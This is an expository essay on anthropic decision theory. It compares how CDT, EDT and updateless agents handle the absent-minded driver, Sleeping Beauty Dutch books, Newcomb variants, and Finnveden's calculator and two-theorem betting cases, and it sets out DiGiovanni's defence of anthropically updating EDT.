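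Wei Dai gives an example under *CDT=EDT=UDT* in which a CDT thirder can keep following a worse plan. The driver now gets 1 for taking the first exit, 0 for the second and 2 for driving past both, so he should always continue. But if he expects to exit every time, he must be at the first intersection. He then exits, because if he continued he would exit at the second and get 0 instead of 1.

The plan of continuing with probability 1/4 also passes the CDT test, although it is the worst plan, with an expected payoff of 0.875. It passes because the slope of the expected payoff is zero at a minimum as well as at a maximum. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* proves that the equilibria of CDT with generalised thirding are exactly the plans whose expected payoff no small change improves, to a first approximation.

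An EDT driver avoids both traps because he compares continuing at both intersections with exiting at both. When there is only one kind of decision, an equilibrium for EDT with generalised double halving is always a best plan. The original calculator bet has only one kind of decision because only the copies that saw "true" have a choice to make.

An EDT agent can also get stuck on a worse plan when it faces two kinds of decision. In an example from the same paper, the agent first chooses L, C or R. If it chooses L, it faces the same choice again without knowing it has already chosen. Later, it may have to choose X or Y. It earns 5 for the sequence L, R, X, 1 for R, Y, and nothing otherwise. Always choosing R and then Y earns 1. The best plan is to toss a coin between L and R each time and then choose X, which earns 5/4 on average.

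But an agent that expects to choose Y gains nothing by ever choosing L, and an agent that always chooses R gains nothing by choosing X. To improve the plan, the agent has to change both choices together, but it makes them in separate decisions. An agent that compares whole policies, as UDT1.1 does, doesn't have this problem.

Finding the best plan is NP-hard even in some games with only one kind of decision, so no fast method for all cases is known and probably none exists. Equilibria can be easier to find. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues show in *Imperfect-Recall Games* that a single agent can find an approximate equilibrium of either kind in reasonable time if moderate precision is enough. For EDT, their result requires a fixed limit on the number of acts available at each decision.

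Their paper also includes a longer version of the driver's trip, in which only the third exit is worth anything, and it is worth 6. The best plan is to exit with probability 1/3 at each intersection, which earns 8/9 on average. A CDT thirder who expects to exit at every intersection he reaches gains nothing by continuing once, because he would then take the second exit. He may therefore keep a plan that earns nothing.

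### What minimal SSA leaves of updating

An EDT agent that follows minimal SSA is updateful because it rules out every world in which nobody has its evidence. But in a large and varied universe, there are hardly any such worlds, so seeing "true" displayed leaves the agent's credence in X at about 50%, whereas it would raise a lone agent's credence to 99%.

The change is gradual. With $N$ copies using independent calculators, the probability that at least one shows "true" is $1 - 0.01^N$ if X is true and $1 - 0.99^N$ if X is false. Under minimal SSA, the ratio of these probabilities is the strength of the evidence. The agent also has to compare how many copies it expects to be betting in each case.

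| Copies | Credence in X after "true" | Expected bettors if X is true, relative to X being false | Most the agent risks to win 1 dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 1 | 99 dollars |
| 10 | 91% | 9.5 | 99 dollars |
| 100 | 61% | 63 | 99 dollars |
| 1,000 | 50% | 99 | 99 dollars |

As the universe grows, the evidence affects the agent's credence less and the number of bettors more, but the limit stays at 99 dollars. With a thousand copies, the agent's calculation is practically the same as an updateless agent's.

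A large population can even protect such an agent from Conitzer's Dutch book. Suppose many Beauties go through the coloured-rooms experiment, each with her own first coin but all with the same second coin. Some wake in white rooms whichever way the second coin lands, so minimal SSA leaves the probability of "opposite" at 1/2 instead of raising it to 2/3. If each Beauty cares about everyone's winnings, she values the waking bet at −3 per Beauty, its ex ante value, and refuses it.

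The drawback is that evidence may barely change the agent's beliefs about the world as a whole. If the universe is large enough for someone to see the same displays through calculator error, the agent remains about 50% confident of X however many reliable calculators it consults. The same applies to its beliefs about physical constants. The agent can still learn about its own surroundings, such as how its coin landed when every copy tosses a separate one.

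### Could CDT agents do as well without literal copies?

The driver's two choices are linked because the same person makes both. In Newcomb's problem, the agent's choice is linked to a predictor, and a CDT agent normally takes both boxes. In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) ask whether different self-locating beliefs (beliefs about which observer one is) would lead such an agent to the best plan.

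The agent might be in the predictor's simulation, where leaving the small box causes the predictor to fill the large one. If the agent is equally likely to be real or simulated, its expected gain under CDT from leaving the small box instead of taking both is 0.5 × 1,000,000 − 0.5 × 1,000 = 499,500 dollars.

If the predictor is only 75% accurate, the expected value in advance is 750,000 dollars for leaving the small box and 251,000 for taking both. Cooper and colleagues model this predictor as one that tosses a coin. On heads, it fills the large box at random. On tails, it simulates the agent and fills the box only if the simulated agent leaves the small one. The agent therefore decides once on heads and twice on tails, as Beauty wakes once or twice. A thirder's credence in being simulated is 1/3, and a halfer's is 1/4.

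With 1,000 dollars in the small box, the CDT thirder and the CDT halfer both leave it. If the box holds 400,000 dollars, leaving it is still the better plan to make in advance, with an expected payoff of 750,000 dollars rather than 650,000. The CDT thirder still leaves it, because 1/3 × 1,000,000 is more than 2/3 × 400,000. The CDT halfer takes both boxes, because 1/4 × 1,000,000 is less than 3/4 × 400,000. As in the driver case, CDT follows the best plan only when combined with the thirder's beliefs.

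Not every link between two agents fits such a model. Let $F(p)$ be the probability that another agent cooperates if this agent's own policy is to cooperate with probability $p$. Cooper and colleagues describe Dorothea, who faces a prisoner's dilemma against her twin Theodora. Theodora has to decide twice, with no memory of the first time, and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. In one version,

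$$F(p) = \tfrac16 + 2p^2 - \tfrac43 p^3$$

This would happen if, each time, Theodora simulated Dorothea three times and followed the majority with probability 5/6. Dorothea would then have credence 1/7 that she is the real Dorothea and 6/7 that she is one of the six simulations. The best plan is to cooperate with probability 0.88, and it passes the CDT test. However, always defecting also passes, as does cooperating with probability 0.36, which is the worst plan of all.

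An exact model of this kind requires $F$ to be a suitable polynomial. The paper's more general method, "generalised generalised thirding", needs no explicit simulations. The agent adjusts its credence in being each predictor or twin according to how strongly that party's behaviour responds to small changes in the agent's policy. Whenever $F$ is differentiable (has a definite slope everywhere), this method works and the best plan always passes the CDT test.

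The approach fails if $F$ can jump. Cooper and colleagues report that in some cases with discontinuous links, no reasonable theory of self-locating belief makes CDT always compatible with the best plan. For example, suppose a predictor fills the large box exactly when the agent's probability of leaving the small one is at least 90%. The best plan is to leave the small box with a probability of exactly 90%, which guarantees the million and gives a 10% chance of the small prize as well. A CDT agent will randomise only if it is indifferent between taking and leaving the small box. The best plan is the same whether the small box holds 1,000 dollars or 2,000, but beliefs that made the agent indifferent in the first case would not do so in the second, so its beliefs about who it is would have to depend on the size of the prize.

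An updateless agent can just compare the policies in this case. The CDT approach has the advantage of explaining the best plan without counting merely evidential links, but the agent must accept that it might be part of the predictor's reasoning.

### Deciding without self-locating beliefs

Armstrong avoids choosing between SIA and SSA. In his anthropic decision theory, Beauty uses only the ordinary probability of the coin, her values, and the fact that her copies will decide alike. He calls this theory the version of updateless decision theory for problems where agents are unsure which observer they are.

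Armstrong derives the theory from principles about decisions. Under one, an agent can commit itself to a future choice, unless its later self forgets the commitment or has different preferences. Beauty can therefore settle on Sunday what she will do when she wakes. Under another, the history of a problem makes no difference if the agents, choices, consequences and probabilities are the same. Suppose Beauty takes an additional drug that makes her forget everything before Monday. He thinks she shouldn't pay to have the memories restored before she decides, since they contain nothing that would help. The choice she would settle on Sunday therefore also applies when the agents had no earlier chance to plan, as when an experimenter creates one person on heads and two on tails.

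What these people should do depends on what they care about. Suppose each can pay $x$ dollars for a ticket that returns 1 dollar if the coin landed tails. If they want to maximise their total winnings, buying is worth

$$\tfrac12(-x) + \tfrac12 \times 2(1-x)$$

and they should pay up to 2/3 of a dollar. If they want to maximise their average winnings, the factor of 2 disappears and they should pay up to half a dollar. The first price looks like a thirder's credence in tails and the second like a halfer's, but both calculations use a probability of 1/2. This is why Armstrong objects to Dutch book arguments for SIA, which he thinks quietly assume how much the copies value one another.

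When the agents are not identical, the theory needs an assumption about how their decisions are related. Armstrong proposes "self-confirming linkings", which are beliefs about this relation that become true if the agents hold them. For example, if two people each believe that either both will buy the ticket or neither will, and each acts on that belief, their choices will match. He presents this as a practical way for agents to benefit, and does not claim that the theory is the ideal standard of rationality.

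He also concludes, more radically, that probability is the wrong tool for questions like Beauty's. Over many experiments, the coin will have landed heads at about a third of her wakings but in about half of the experiments, and he sees no neutral way to choose which frequency her credence should match. That explains why bets alone can't settle the dispute between halfers and thirders. But Beauty might still wonder how the coin landed when she has nothing to bet on, and anthropic decision theory gives her no answer.

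## What can be said for updating all the same?

Someone who wants to know how the coin landed needs a rule for updating, even when there is nothing to bet on. Anthony DiGiovanni's *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (2024) argues that EDT agents can have one. He defends an agent that updates by SIA or maximal SSA, adds up the payoffs across its correlated agents as EDT requires, and accepts whatever bets then look good, including Briggs's.

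Critics of such an agent often assume what DiGiovanni calls pragmatism. On this view, a way of updating is reasonable only if the agent acts on the resulting beliefs and those acts meet certain standards, such as avoiding a sure loss. His arguments against pragmatism don't all support the same conclusion. Some concern when a loss counts against an agent, and others concern the purpose of beliefs.

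### Does the earlier standpoint still count?

When Beauty wakes and hears Briggs's second offer, she can no longer change her decision about the Sunday bet. The new bet looks good by her updated beliefs, and DiGiovanni sees no mistake in accepting it, whether or not she took the Sunday bet. The two bets together guarantee a loss, but she is now choosing only whether to accept the second.

Brian Hedden defends a general view that supports this in *Time-Slice Rationality*. He argues that, when we assess rationality, the relation between two time-slices of one person (that person at two different moments) is not importantly different from the relation between two people. Lenman, reviewing the book in *Reasons without Humans*, divides the view into two claims: all requirements of rationality apply at a single moment, and a person should treat their beliefs about their own attitudes at other times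 like beliefs about other people's attitudes. DiGiovanni applies this to Beauty's kind of problem by distinguishing "0-you", who faces the first decision, from "1-you", who faces the second. Neither entirely controls what the two of them do together.

Hedden (2012), in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, rejects Dutch book arguments that draw conclusions about rational belief from how agents behave over time. Such arguments can wrongly imply that ordinary forgetting is irrational. Suppose someone is certain that they ate toast this morning but expects to be only 50% confident of it in a year. For 95 cents, a bookmaker can sell them a ticket that will eventually pay 1 dollar if they ate toast, then buy it back in a year for 55 cents. Each trade looks good to them at the time, but they are certain to lose 40 cents overall.

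The comparison fits Beauty quite well, since she forgets too, but it fits White and Black, Conitzer's two people with a joint account, less well. They have forgotten nothing, they want exactly the same thing, and each already takes the other's choice into account. Yet each values the waking bet at +4, although it was worth −3 in advance. Time-slice rationality can explain why a joint loss need not make either person irrational, but it doesn't show that either has calculated the bet's value correctly.

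The view also creates a problem for defenders of updating, because, as Hedden acknowledges, it conflicts with Conditionalization, the principle that a person's new credences should equal their old ones conditional on what they have since learned. A defender of updating therefore has to present it as a requirement that a person's present beliefs fit their present evidence. DiGiovanni's likelihood ratios allow this, since they compare how probable the agent's current evidence is in different possible worlds.

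A participant in a thread that Finnveden started defends the squared odds more directly, with a case that seems similar to the calculator bet. A single agent checks whether X is true on a calculator that is right 99% of the time, and sees "true". There is then a 99% chance that someone makes $N$ clones of the agent if the display was right, and a 1% chance if it was wrong. If the agent and all its clones can bet on X, the agent should risk up to about 9,801 dollars to win 1, because it has learned both that X is probably true and that there are probably many clones.

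The answer in the thread is that 9,801 dollars is also the best limit ex ante in this case, whereas the best limit in the original calculator bet is 99 dollars. That seems right, because the cloning is a second chance event and so there are two likelihood ratios of 99 to multiply, rather than the one in the calculator bet.

DiGiovanni concedes that he can't refute someone who treats ex ante value as a basic standard. He objects that a Dutch book argument should persuade people who don't already hold that standard, but it gives them no reason to adopt it. He is more persuaded by the principle that an agent should act on how likely each world now is and on what the agent's decision indicates about other agents. He sees no reason to give a world in which the coin landed the other way the weight it had on Sunday, because that world doesn't exist.

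### Committing in advance

An updateful EDT agent chooses the best act available, and the available acts sometimes include binding itself to a plan. If Beauty can do this on Sunday, she binds herself to refuse the waking bet, because she sees that accepting every bet would guarantee a loss. Similarly, an agent that can commit before its calculator shows anything will rule out the 1,000-dollar bet. DiGiovanni concludes that it is wrong to call these agents predictably exploitable without asking whether they can commit.

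One might object that Beauty doesn't really hold her later credence of 1/3, since it then has no effect on what she does. DiGiovanni replies that EDT tells an agent to use its beliefs when choosing among available acts, and her commitment has left only one. She would still use the credence in any decision she had not settled beforehand.

However, intending to do something does not commit a person to doing it. In transparent Newcomb, a person might firmly intend to leave the small box but reconsider on seeing the million dollars. DiGiovanni thinks everyday intentions usually hold because nothing relevant changes before the person acts, or because forming the intention changes the later incentives. Someone who has worked up the willpower to go to the gym finds it easier to continue than to turn back, and someone who has promised to keep a secret would feel guilty about telling it. He doubts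 that any amount of resolve would make him feel worse about taking both boxes once he could see the money.

An agent that can't bind its later self can still predict what that self will do and plan around it, for example by refusing the first in a series of bets. This helps little against Briggs, because Beauty's average loss comes entirely from the waking bet. To avoid that loss, she has to change what she does when she wakes.

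Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne suggested that a decision theory is not to blame for bad results that arise only when agents can't bind themselves. In *Binding and Its Consequences*, Meacham (2009) objects to this appeal to commitment because the ability to bind oneself adds new options and so changes the decision problem. Saying that the agent would have done well with that ability amounts to saying that it would have done well in a different situation.

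Meacham uses an example from Arntzenius that involves neither copies nor amnesia. The Yankees will play the Red Sox ten times and have a 90% chance of winning each game. A bet on the Yankees wins 1 dollar or loses 2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins 2 dollars or loses 1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the agent whether it will win the bet. Whichever it hears, the Red Sox bet has the better payoff, because it wins more and loses less. An updateful EDT agent therefore always bets on the Red Sox and loses an average of 7 dollars over the series, whereas always betting on the Yankees would have earned an average of 7 dollars.

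Meacham agrees that we shouldn't blame a theory for a result that no theory could avoid without binding. But another theory avoids this one. "Committal decision theory" tells an agent to follow the strategy it would have bound itself to, even if it never did so. If $CS$ is a strategy covering every decision the agent might face, the evidential version of its value is

$$CoEU(CS) = \sum_i ic(w_i \mid CS)\,iu(w_i)$$

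where $ic$ and $iu$ are the agent's initial credences and utilities. This is close to UDT1.1, and an agent that follows it bets on the Yankees. Meacham admits that it has odd consequences of its own. It tells an alcoholic who likes the atmosphere of the local bar to go there and not drink, even if she will probably give in once she arrives.

Meacham's criticism applies to anyone who excuses Beauty because she could not bind herself. DiGiovanni doesn't need that excuse, since he thinks an unbound Beauty chooses correctly. But then the possibility of commitment does nothing to support her choice, which depends entirely on his claim that Sunday's standpoint no longer counts. Each writer accuses the other side of assuming what it has to prove on this point. Meacham considers why anyone should act on initial credences instead of current ones, and replies that the challenge is circular if "reasonable"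 already means whatever standard decision theory recommends. DiGiovanni makes the same complaint about people who say that leaving the small box is the best policy even from the later self's perspective, since that policy is best only according to a prior the later self has given up.

### Agents that modify themselves

Wei Dai raised a different worry about commitment in the comments under *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*. An agent may expect its future self to act against its present preferences, either because that self will update or because it will be selfish. The agent may also not want to fix an exact plan, since its future self will be better at working out what to do. Dai thinks such an agent should, if it can, make itself permanently updateless and unselfish. If this is common, most agents in the universe will descend from agents that did so. It would then be strange if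 updating were correct, because hardly any agents would update.

DiGiovanni agrees that such a modification can make sense, but only relative to the prior the agent has when it makes the change. The agent can still update on everything it learned before then. Being in the minority doesn't trouble him either, because the other agents refuse to update only because their predecessors bound them, and he had no such predecessor. This seems fair, since the number of agents who follow a rule is evidence for it only if they adopted it because it is correct, and these agents would have inherited it because it served someone else's aims.

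Dai then asked why the date of the modification should matter. Suppose a person resolves today that, once philosophers have settled the question, they will become updateless using today's prior. When that day comes, they could reflect that they would have made the same resolution at fifteen if they had known about updatelessness, and that only a historical accident prevented it. Dai asked why they shouldn't then use the prior they had at fifteen. DiGiovanni replied that a hypothetical earlier self might regret the missing resolution, but that from his current perspective there is no mistake to correct.

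The date at which an agent becomes updateless can make a large difference. Suppose the copies in the calculator case consult two independent calculators, and both show "true". The best limit ex ante on what to risk is 99², or 9,801 dollars. An agent that updates throughout will risk up to 99⁴, about 96 million. An agent that becomes updateless between the two displays starts from odds of 99:1 and adds up over the copies that will see "true" both times, so its limit is 99³, or 970,299 dollars. It counts the second display once but will always count the first one twice. DiGiovanni can accept this, since he doesn't think that counting the first display in both ways was a mistake. If it was a mistake, a late commitment reduces its effect but doesn't remove it.

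### Should beliefs depend on values?

Double-updating affects only agents that follow EDT and care about others in their position. DiGiovanni argues that if these agents should avoid it by not updating, then what an agent should believe depends on its decision theory and values. If two EDT agents, one selfish and one impartial, both saw "true" on their calculators, the selfish one could be 99% confident of X while the impartial one stayed at 50%. The impartial one would become surer of X, a mathematical statement, by becoming more selfish. DiGiovanni knows of no other subject on which beliefs should depend on an agent's decision theory or values. He adds that nobody is certain of EDT, so it is unclear how far someone who only leans towards it should refrain from updating.

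One commenter agrees that adjusting beliefs in this way would be ad hoc but draws a different conclusion. The commenter thinks that if two views work separately but clash when combined, something in the combination must be wrong.

DiGiovanni also thinks beliefs don't need to be justified by betting arguments. Someone who made only one decision in their life could never be exploited by a series of bets, but would still have reason to form beliefs carefully. He finds it inconsistent of Christiano to let principles such as simplicity constrain an agent's prior while allowing no similar principles about how to update it.

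These arguments are strong against anyone who chooses minimal SSA only because it makes EDT agents bet well. They are much weaker against updateless EDT, which can leave beliefs unchanged and use the prior only for decisions. To defend the updateful agent's bets, DiGiovanni also has to show that the agent's decision weights should equal its beliefs, and for that he relies on the intuitive appeal of maximising expected value using one's updated beliefs.

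### Ten people and the red jackets

DiGiovanni also argues that minimal SSA can fail by the ex ante standard itself. He adapts a case from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. Ten people sit in separate cubicles. God picks one of them at random and then tosses a fair coin. On heads, only that person gets a red jacket. On tails, all ten do. Everyone who has a red jacket may take a bet that wins 1 + $C$ dollars on heads and loses 1 dollar on tails. Before the toss, the policy of accepting is worth

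$$\tfrac12 \times \tfrac1{10}(1+C) - \tfrac12 \times 1$$

to each person, which is negative whenever $C$ is below 9.

Now suppose that a woman finds she has a red jacket. Under minimal SSA, she keeps a credence of 1/2 in heads, because someone was going to have a red jacket either way. She knows that the others would go through the same conscious reasoning, but unconscious differences could lead them to a different choice. Let $r$ be the amount by which her accepting raises the probability that each of the others accepts. If she cares about everyone's winnings, the bet is worth

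$$\tfrac12(1+C) - \tfrac12(1+9r)$$

to her, so she accepts whenever $C$ is above 9$r$. If $r$ is one half and $C$ is 5, she values the bet at +25 cents, although accepting it was worth −20 cents per person in advance. By not updating, she has avoided counting the nine other jackets in her beliefs, but because the correlation is weak, she barely counts them in her decision.

SIA leads to the opposite error. It gives tails ten times the weight of heads, so an agent who uses it accepts only when $C$ is above 9 + 90$r$. Maximal SSA gives the same result if the ten people are the only observers.

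| Link to the others ($r$) | Smallest $C$ with minimal SSA | Smallest $C$ with SIA | Smallest $C$ ex ante |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| **0.1** | 0.9 | 18 | 9 |
| **0.5** | 4.5 | 54 | 9 |
| **1** | 9 | 99 | 9 |

SIA gives the right limit when the choices are unrelated, and minimal SSA gives it when they match perfectly. Neither works in between.

DiGiovanni says that an agent who declined to update at all would have the same problem. This is true if the agent takes her jacket as given and merely keeps heads at 1/2. But a fully updateless agent goes back to before God handed out the jackets. On heads, there is then only a 1/10 chance that the jacket is hers, and a 9/10 chance that it belongs to someone whose choice is only partly linked to hers. The bet is worth

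$$\tfrac12(1+C)(0.1+0.9r) - \tfrac12(1+9r) = \tfrac12(1+9r)\left(\frac{1+C}{10}-1\right)$$

which is positive exactly when $C$ is above 9, however strong or weak the link. The red jackets therefore undermine the claim that EDT with minimal SSA is always safe, but they support updateless EDT.

### The case for SIA and maximal SSA

If betting behaviour doesn't settle how to update, something else has to. DiGiovanni starts with ordinary probability theory and asks how likely it is that "I observe $x$" in a given world $w$. I have to exist there, and I have to be one of the observers who see $x$:

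$$P(\text{I observe } x \mid w) = P(\text{I exist} \mid w) \times \sum_{i \text{ sees } x} P(\text{I am } i \mid w, \text{I exist})$$

He then suggests that "I" refers to a first-person perspective which, without further information, is equally likely to belong to any observer in the world. The sum then equals $n_x(w)/n(w)$, the share of observers who see $x$. If I was certain to exist in any suitable world, this share needs no further factor, and the result is maximal SSA. If my chance of existing was proportional to the number of observers, multiplying the share by that chance cancels $n(w)$, and the result is SIA.

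Minimal SSA starts from a different view of what "I" means, on which I am simply whichever observer I am, and nobody assigned me a place at random. DiGiovanni has some sympathy for this view and offers his own only as a plausible alternative.

Jesse Clifton, who has written with DiGiovanni, favors minimal SSA and gives an analogy. An urn holds either 10 balls or 100, with equal probability, and someone draws one ball. Nobody would count 110 possible balls and conclude that the urn is ten times as likely to hold 100. The analogy counts against SIA, which favors worlds merely for having more observers, but not against maximal SSA, which gives both possibilities equal weight.

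Unlike minimal SSA, maximal SSA lets an agent in a large universe learn from its calculator. That is a good reason to prefer maximal SSA as an account of belief, and it does not depend on how the agent bets.

### Buy and copy

Finnveden thinks one consequence of combining SIA with EDT is decisive against the combination. In the example, an agent cares only about how much money goes to a certain charity. It can donate $10 now or spend it on a lottery ticket with a 1% chance of winning $100. It can also cheaply create up to 1,000 copies of itself in any epistemic state it likes. One policy open to it is to buy the ticket and, if it wins, create 1,000 copies with its present observations.

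If the agent wins, 1,001 observers will have those observations, and if it loses, there will be only one. SIA weights the two cases accordingly, so on the supposition that it follows this policy, the agent expects to donate

$$100 \times \frac{0.01 \times 1001}{0.01 \times 1001 + 0.99 \times 1} = 91$$

dollars. That beats donating the 10 dollars directly, so the agent buys the ticket. By the ordinary odds, the ticket is worth 1 dollar. The agent wouldn't need many copies to make this mistake: ten would make it indifferent, and with eleven it would buy.

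The copies place no bets and give nothing to the charity. In the calculator case, more copies meant more winnings, but here they only make winning seem more likely to the agent. Maximal SSA gives nearly the same answer in a world with many other observers. Under minimal SSA, someone has the agent's observations whether the ticket wins or loses, so the chance of winning stays at 1% and the agent doesn't buy.

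Clifton agrees that buying the ticket is bad, but he blames EDT for managing the news, not its combination with updating. He recommends considering a theory based on what would happen if the agent chose differently. As he understands it, an agent following such a theory would not buy the ticket. That agent could still update. He also doubts that updateful EDT is clearly wrong about the calculator bet.

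Another participant in the thread asked whether EDT ever manages the news badly without anthropic updating. If it doesn't, the combination is to blame after all. Clifton answered that EDT always manages the news, since it picks the act that would be the best news, and pointed to XOR blackmail as another case where this looks silly. There, a perfect predictor sends a letter asking for money if either a disaster has happened or the recipient will pay, but not both. A recipient who pays can infer that there was no disaster, so an updateful EDT agent pays. The reply was that being glad to hear what one has decided is reasonable in itself, so critics need to show concrete cases where it leads an agent to act wrongly.

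XOR blackmail doesn't help Clifton much here, because an updateless EDT agent refuses to pay. Ex ante, a policy of paying costs money and leaves the disaster just as likely. The smoking lesion is a better example. In that case, a lesion causes both cancer and a desire to smoke, while smoking itself is harmless. If smoking is still evidence of the lesion once the agent has taken its desires into account, an EDT agent won't smoke, even if it hasn't updated on anything. So an EDT agent can manage the news without updating. But buying the ticket requires both EDT and a rule such as SIA, so an agent can avoid it by giving up either one.

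DiGiovanni mentions cases of this kind in a footnote to *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*. He considers them counterintuitive but no different in kind from the other objections, and notes that an EDT agent could commit in advance to refusing blackmail. That defence is weaker against Finnveden's case. Beauty could commit on Sunday, when SIA and the prior agree, but Finnveden's agent already favors the policy when it could commit to something else, because its copies would share its observations at that moment. An earlier commitment might help, but the agent can put its copies in any epistemic state, including the one in which it would have made that commitment.

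### Do verdicts about cases count as evidence?

Much of the argument so far has relied on judgements that a certain choice is obviously bad. Meacham openly accepts this method, holding that we are justified in adopting a decision rule to the extent that it gives the intuitively correct advice. DiGiovanni rejects it in *How to not do decision theory backwards* (2026), arguing that "someone should choose an act" means that they have decisive reasons to choose it, and that a strong feeling that they should is not a further reason. Such a feeling can help us find reasons, but we then have to judge those reasons on their own merits.

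DiGiovanni opens with the example of a friend who plays a complicated dice game at a casino. The friend can't work out the odds but feels sure that playing is right, so he assigns high probabilities to the outcomes in which he wins. DiGiovanni thinks that people who choose a decision theory because it agrees with their verdicts reason similarly.

DiGiovanni says we should treat strong intuitions as evidence of reasons we can't yet put into words only if such intuitions have a good track record, and that nobody has shown one for puzzles like these. For a similar reason, he distrusts his own first reaction to the calculator bet in Finnveden's thread. Finnveden calls the errors mundane, but nobody has observed what happens when a great many copies of a person bet together.

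He thinks the argument probably also undermines most Dutch book arguments. A person's beliefs and values give them reasons for their preferences, which in turn give them reasons for their choices. If a series of choices ends in a loss, we can't tell from that alone what was wrong with any one of them. Someone worried about such losses can make commitments without changing their beliefs or decision theory.

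This weakens Finnveden's case if that case rests only on how absurd the purchase seems. It weakens the calculator objection less, because that objection gives a reason people can assess, which is that the agent counts one display twice. DiGiovanni can accept the arithmetic and still deny that an average over possible worlds should matter to an agent that now thinks one of them very unlikely.

That answer is most convincing when there is only one bet. If the copies face many such bets, each about a different statement with a prior of 50%, about half the statements will be false, and the copies will actually lose money overall. Even an agent that cares only about the actual world has reason to object to that loss.

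## Do proofs raise the same problem, and which prior should be used?

Because a calculator's display is an observation, an agent that wants to avoid double-updating could stop updating on observations but still revise its credences when it works something out for itself. Finnveden at first thought this might be acceptable, but he then constructed a case in which agents learn only by proving theorems, never prove anything false, and still accept bets that lose money on average.

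### Two theorems and one conjunction

Suppose two mathematical statements, Y1 and Y2, are independent and each 50% likely to be true. X is the statement that both are true, so its prior probability is 25%. Half of the $N$ copies of an agent try to prove Y1 and the other half try to prove Y2. Any copy that tries to prove a true statement succeeds, and no copy has time for a second attempt. Each copy that finds a proof may then bet on X.

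| | Prior probability | Copies with a proof | X |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both true** | 1/4 | $N$ | true |
| **Only Y1 true** | 1/4 | $N/2$ | false |
| **Only Y2 true** | 1/4 | $N/2$ | false |
| **Neither true** | 1/4 | 0 | false |

Let $L$ again be the number of dollars a copy must risk to win one. Ex ante, the policy of accepting after finding a proof is worth

$$\tfrac14 N - \tfrac14 \times \tfrac{N}{2} L - \tfrac14 \times \tfrac{N}{2} L = \tfrac{N}{4}(1 - L)$$

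The fair odds are therefore 1 to 1. A lone agent would agree, because once it has proved Y1, X depends only on Y2 and has a probability of 50%.

An updateful EDT agent that has proved Y1 rules out the last two rows and gives each of the others a weight of one half. If its choice is evidence about everyone who has a proof, it expects $N$ copies to bet if X is true and $N/2$ if X is false. It values the bet at

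$$\tfrac12 N - \tfrac12 \times \tfrac{N}{2} L$$

which is positive up to $L$ = 2. So it bets at 2 to 1, and at that stake the policy loses an average of 25 cents per copy.

The likelihood ratio counts twice here too. Nobody bets if both statements are false, so that row can be left out, which makes the prior odds on X 1:2. Any given copy is twice as likely to have a proof if X is true, which brings the odds to 1:1. The agent then expects twice as many bettors if X is true, and ends at 2:1. SIA and the two versions of SSA give the same result, because the same number of copies have proved Y1 in each of the first two rows and none have in the others.

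Finnveden considers this argument somewhat weaker than the one about calculators. Bets on a half-proved conjunction are less common than unreliable evidence about mathematics, and as far as he can tell, the lottery ticket with a thousand copies has no counterpart for proofs. The error is also smaller. A calculator that is right 99% of the time multiplies the agent's limit by 99, but two theorems multiply it by 2, whatever their prior probability. This factor can grow with more theorems. If X is the conjunction of ten statements, each 10% likely, and a tenth of the copies work on each, the limit is about 5.3 times too high.

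Real proofs can also contain mistakes. If each of a mathematician's proofs has a 1% chance of being wrong, and copies of the mathematician make mistakes independently, the original calculator argument applies to the proofs too. The two-theorem case shows that the problem would remain even if proofs were perfectly reliable.

### The bets of May 2026

In May 2026, Finnveden turned the case into a Dutch book. The bookmaker offers each copy one bet before it attempts its proof and another if it succeeds. The table shows one copy's winnings in dollars.

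| | X is true | Own statement true, X false | Own statement false |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Before the attempt** | −1.00 | +1.10 | 0 |
| **After the proof** | +0.70 | −1.20 | no bet |
| **Total** | −0.30 | −0.10 | 0 |

Before the attempt, the first two columns each have a probability of 1/4, so the first bet is worth 1/4 × 1.10 − 1/4 × 1.00, or 2.5 cents, and every copy accepts. After proving its statement, an updateful EDT agent adds up over everyone with a proof and values the other bet at

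$$\tfrac12 \times 0.70N - \tfrac12 \times 1.20 \times \tfrac{N}{2} = 0.05N$$

It accepts this bet too. If it had counted only its own winnings, it would have valued the bet at −25 cents and refused it.

A copy whose statement is false breaks even, so the loss is not quite certain. The bookmaker could make it certain by adding a 2-cent charge to the first bet, payable if the copy's statement is false. The copies would still value that bet at 1.5 cents.

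These bets have the same structure as Conitzer's bets for White and Black, with finding a proof in place of waking up. They are possible even though the agent conditions its beliefs in the ordinary way, because its betting odds don't match its credences. An updateful EDT agent with a proof has a credence of 50% in X but bets as if it were 67%. *Non-Factive Kolmogorov Conditionalization* recounts a theorem by Brian Skyrms that rules out a Dutch book only against agents who obey the probability axioms, update by conditioning, and bet at odds that match their credences.

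Some other Dutch books result from faulty credences. *Self-locating belief and diachronic Dutch Books* describes an agent whose credence in a possibility $w_1$ starts at 1/2 and rises to 2/3 whichever of two pieces of evidence it receives. The agent first accepts a bet that loses 3 dollars if $w_1$ is true and wins 3 otherwise, then a bet that wins 2 if $w_1$ is true and loses 4 otherwise. It loses 1 dollar either way, because it could have predicted that its credence would rise. A copy that attempts a proof can't predict such a rise. Its credence in X rises to 50% if it succeeds and falls to zero if it fails, and the average is the 25% it started with.

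### The link between the two groups

The calculator argument assumed only a correlation between copies that had seen the same display. The two-theorem case also assumes that someone who has proved Y1 treats their choice as evidence about the choices of people who have proved Y2. Without this extra assumption, the agent expects $N/2$ copies to bet regardless of whether X is true, and its limit is the correct 1 dollar. If accepting raises by $q$ the probability that each copy in the other group accepts, the limit is $1 + q$.

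The bets of May 2026 therefore work only if $q$ is above about 71%. For a lower $q$, the bookmaker would need stakes closer to even. If $q$ = 0.1, he could offer −1.00 and +1.01 before the proof, then +0.98 and −1.05 after it. Both bets look good to the agent, but together they lose it 2 cents if X is true and 4 cents if only its own statement is true.

Such a link is plausible for the same reason Conitzer gives for the white and black rooms. The two proofs might require different skills, but deciding how much to stake on X after finding one takes the same reasoning in both groups.

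One participant in the discussion argues that the result does not depend on logic in particular. Guesses about two independent physical constants could replace the theorems without changing any of the numbers above, just as the Hubble constant could replace the mathematical statement in the calculator bet. On this view, the case differs from the calculator bet only in which agents the choice is evidence about.

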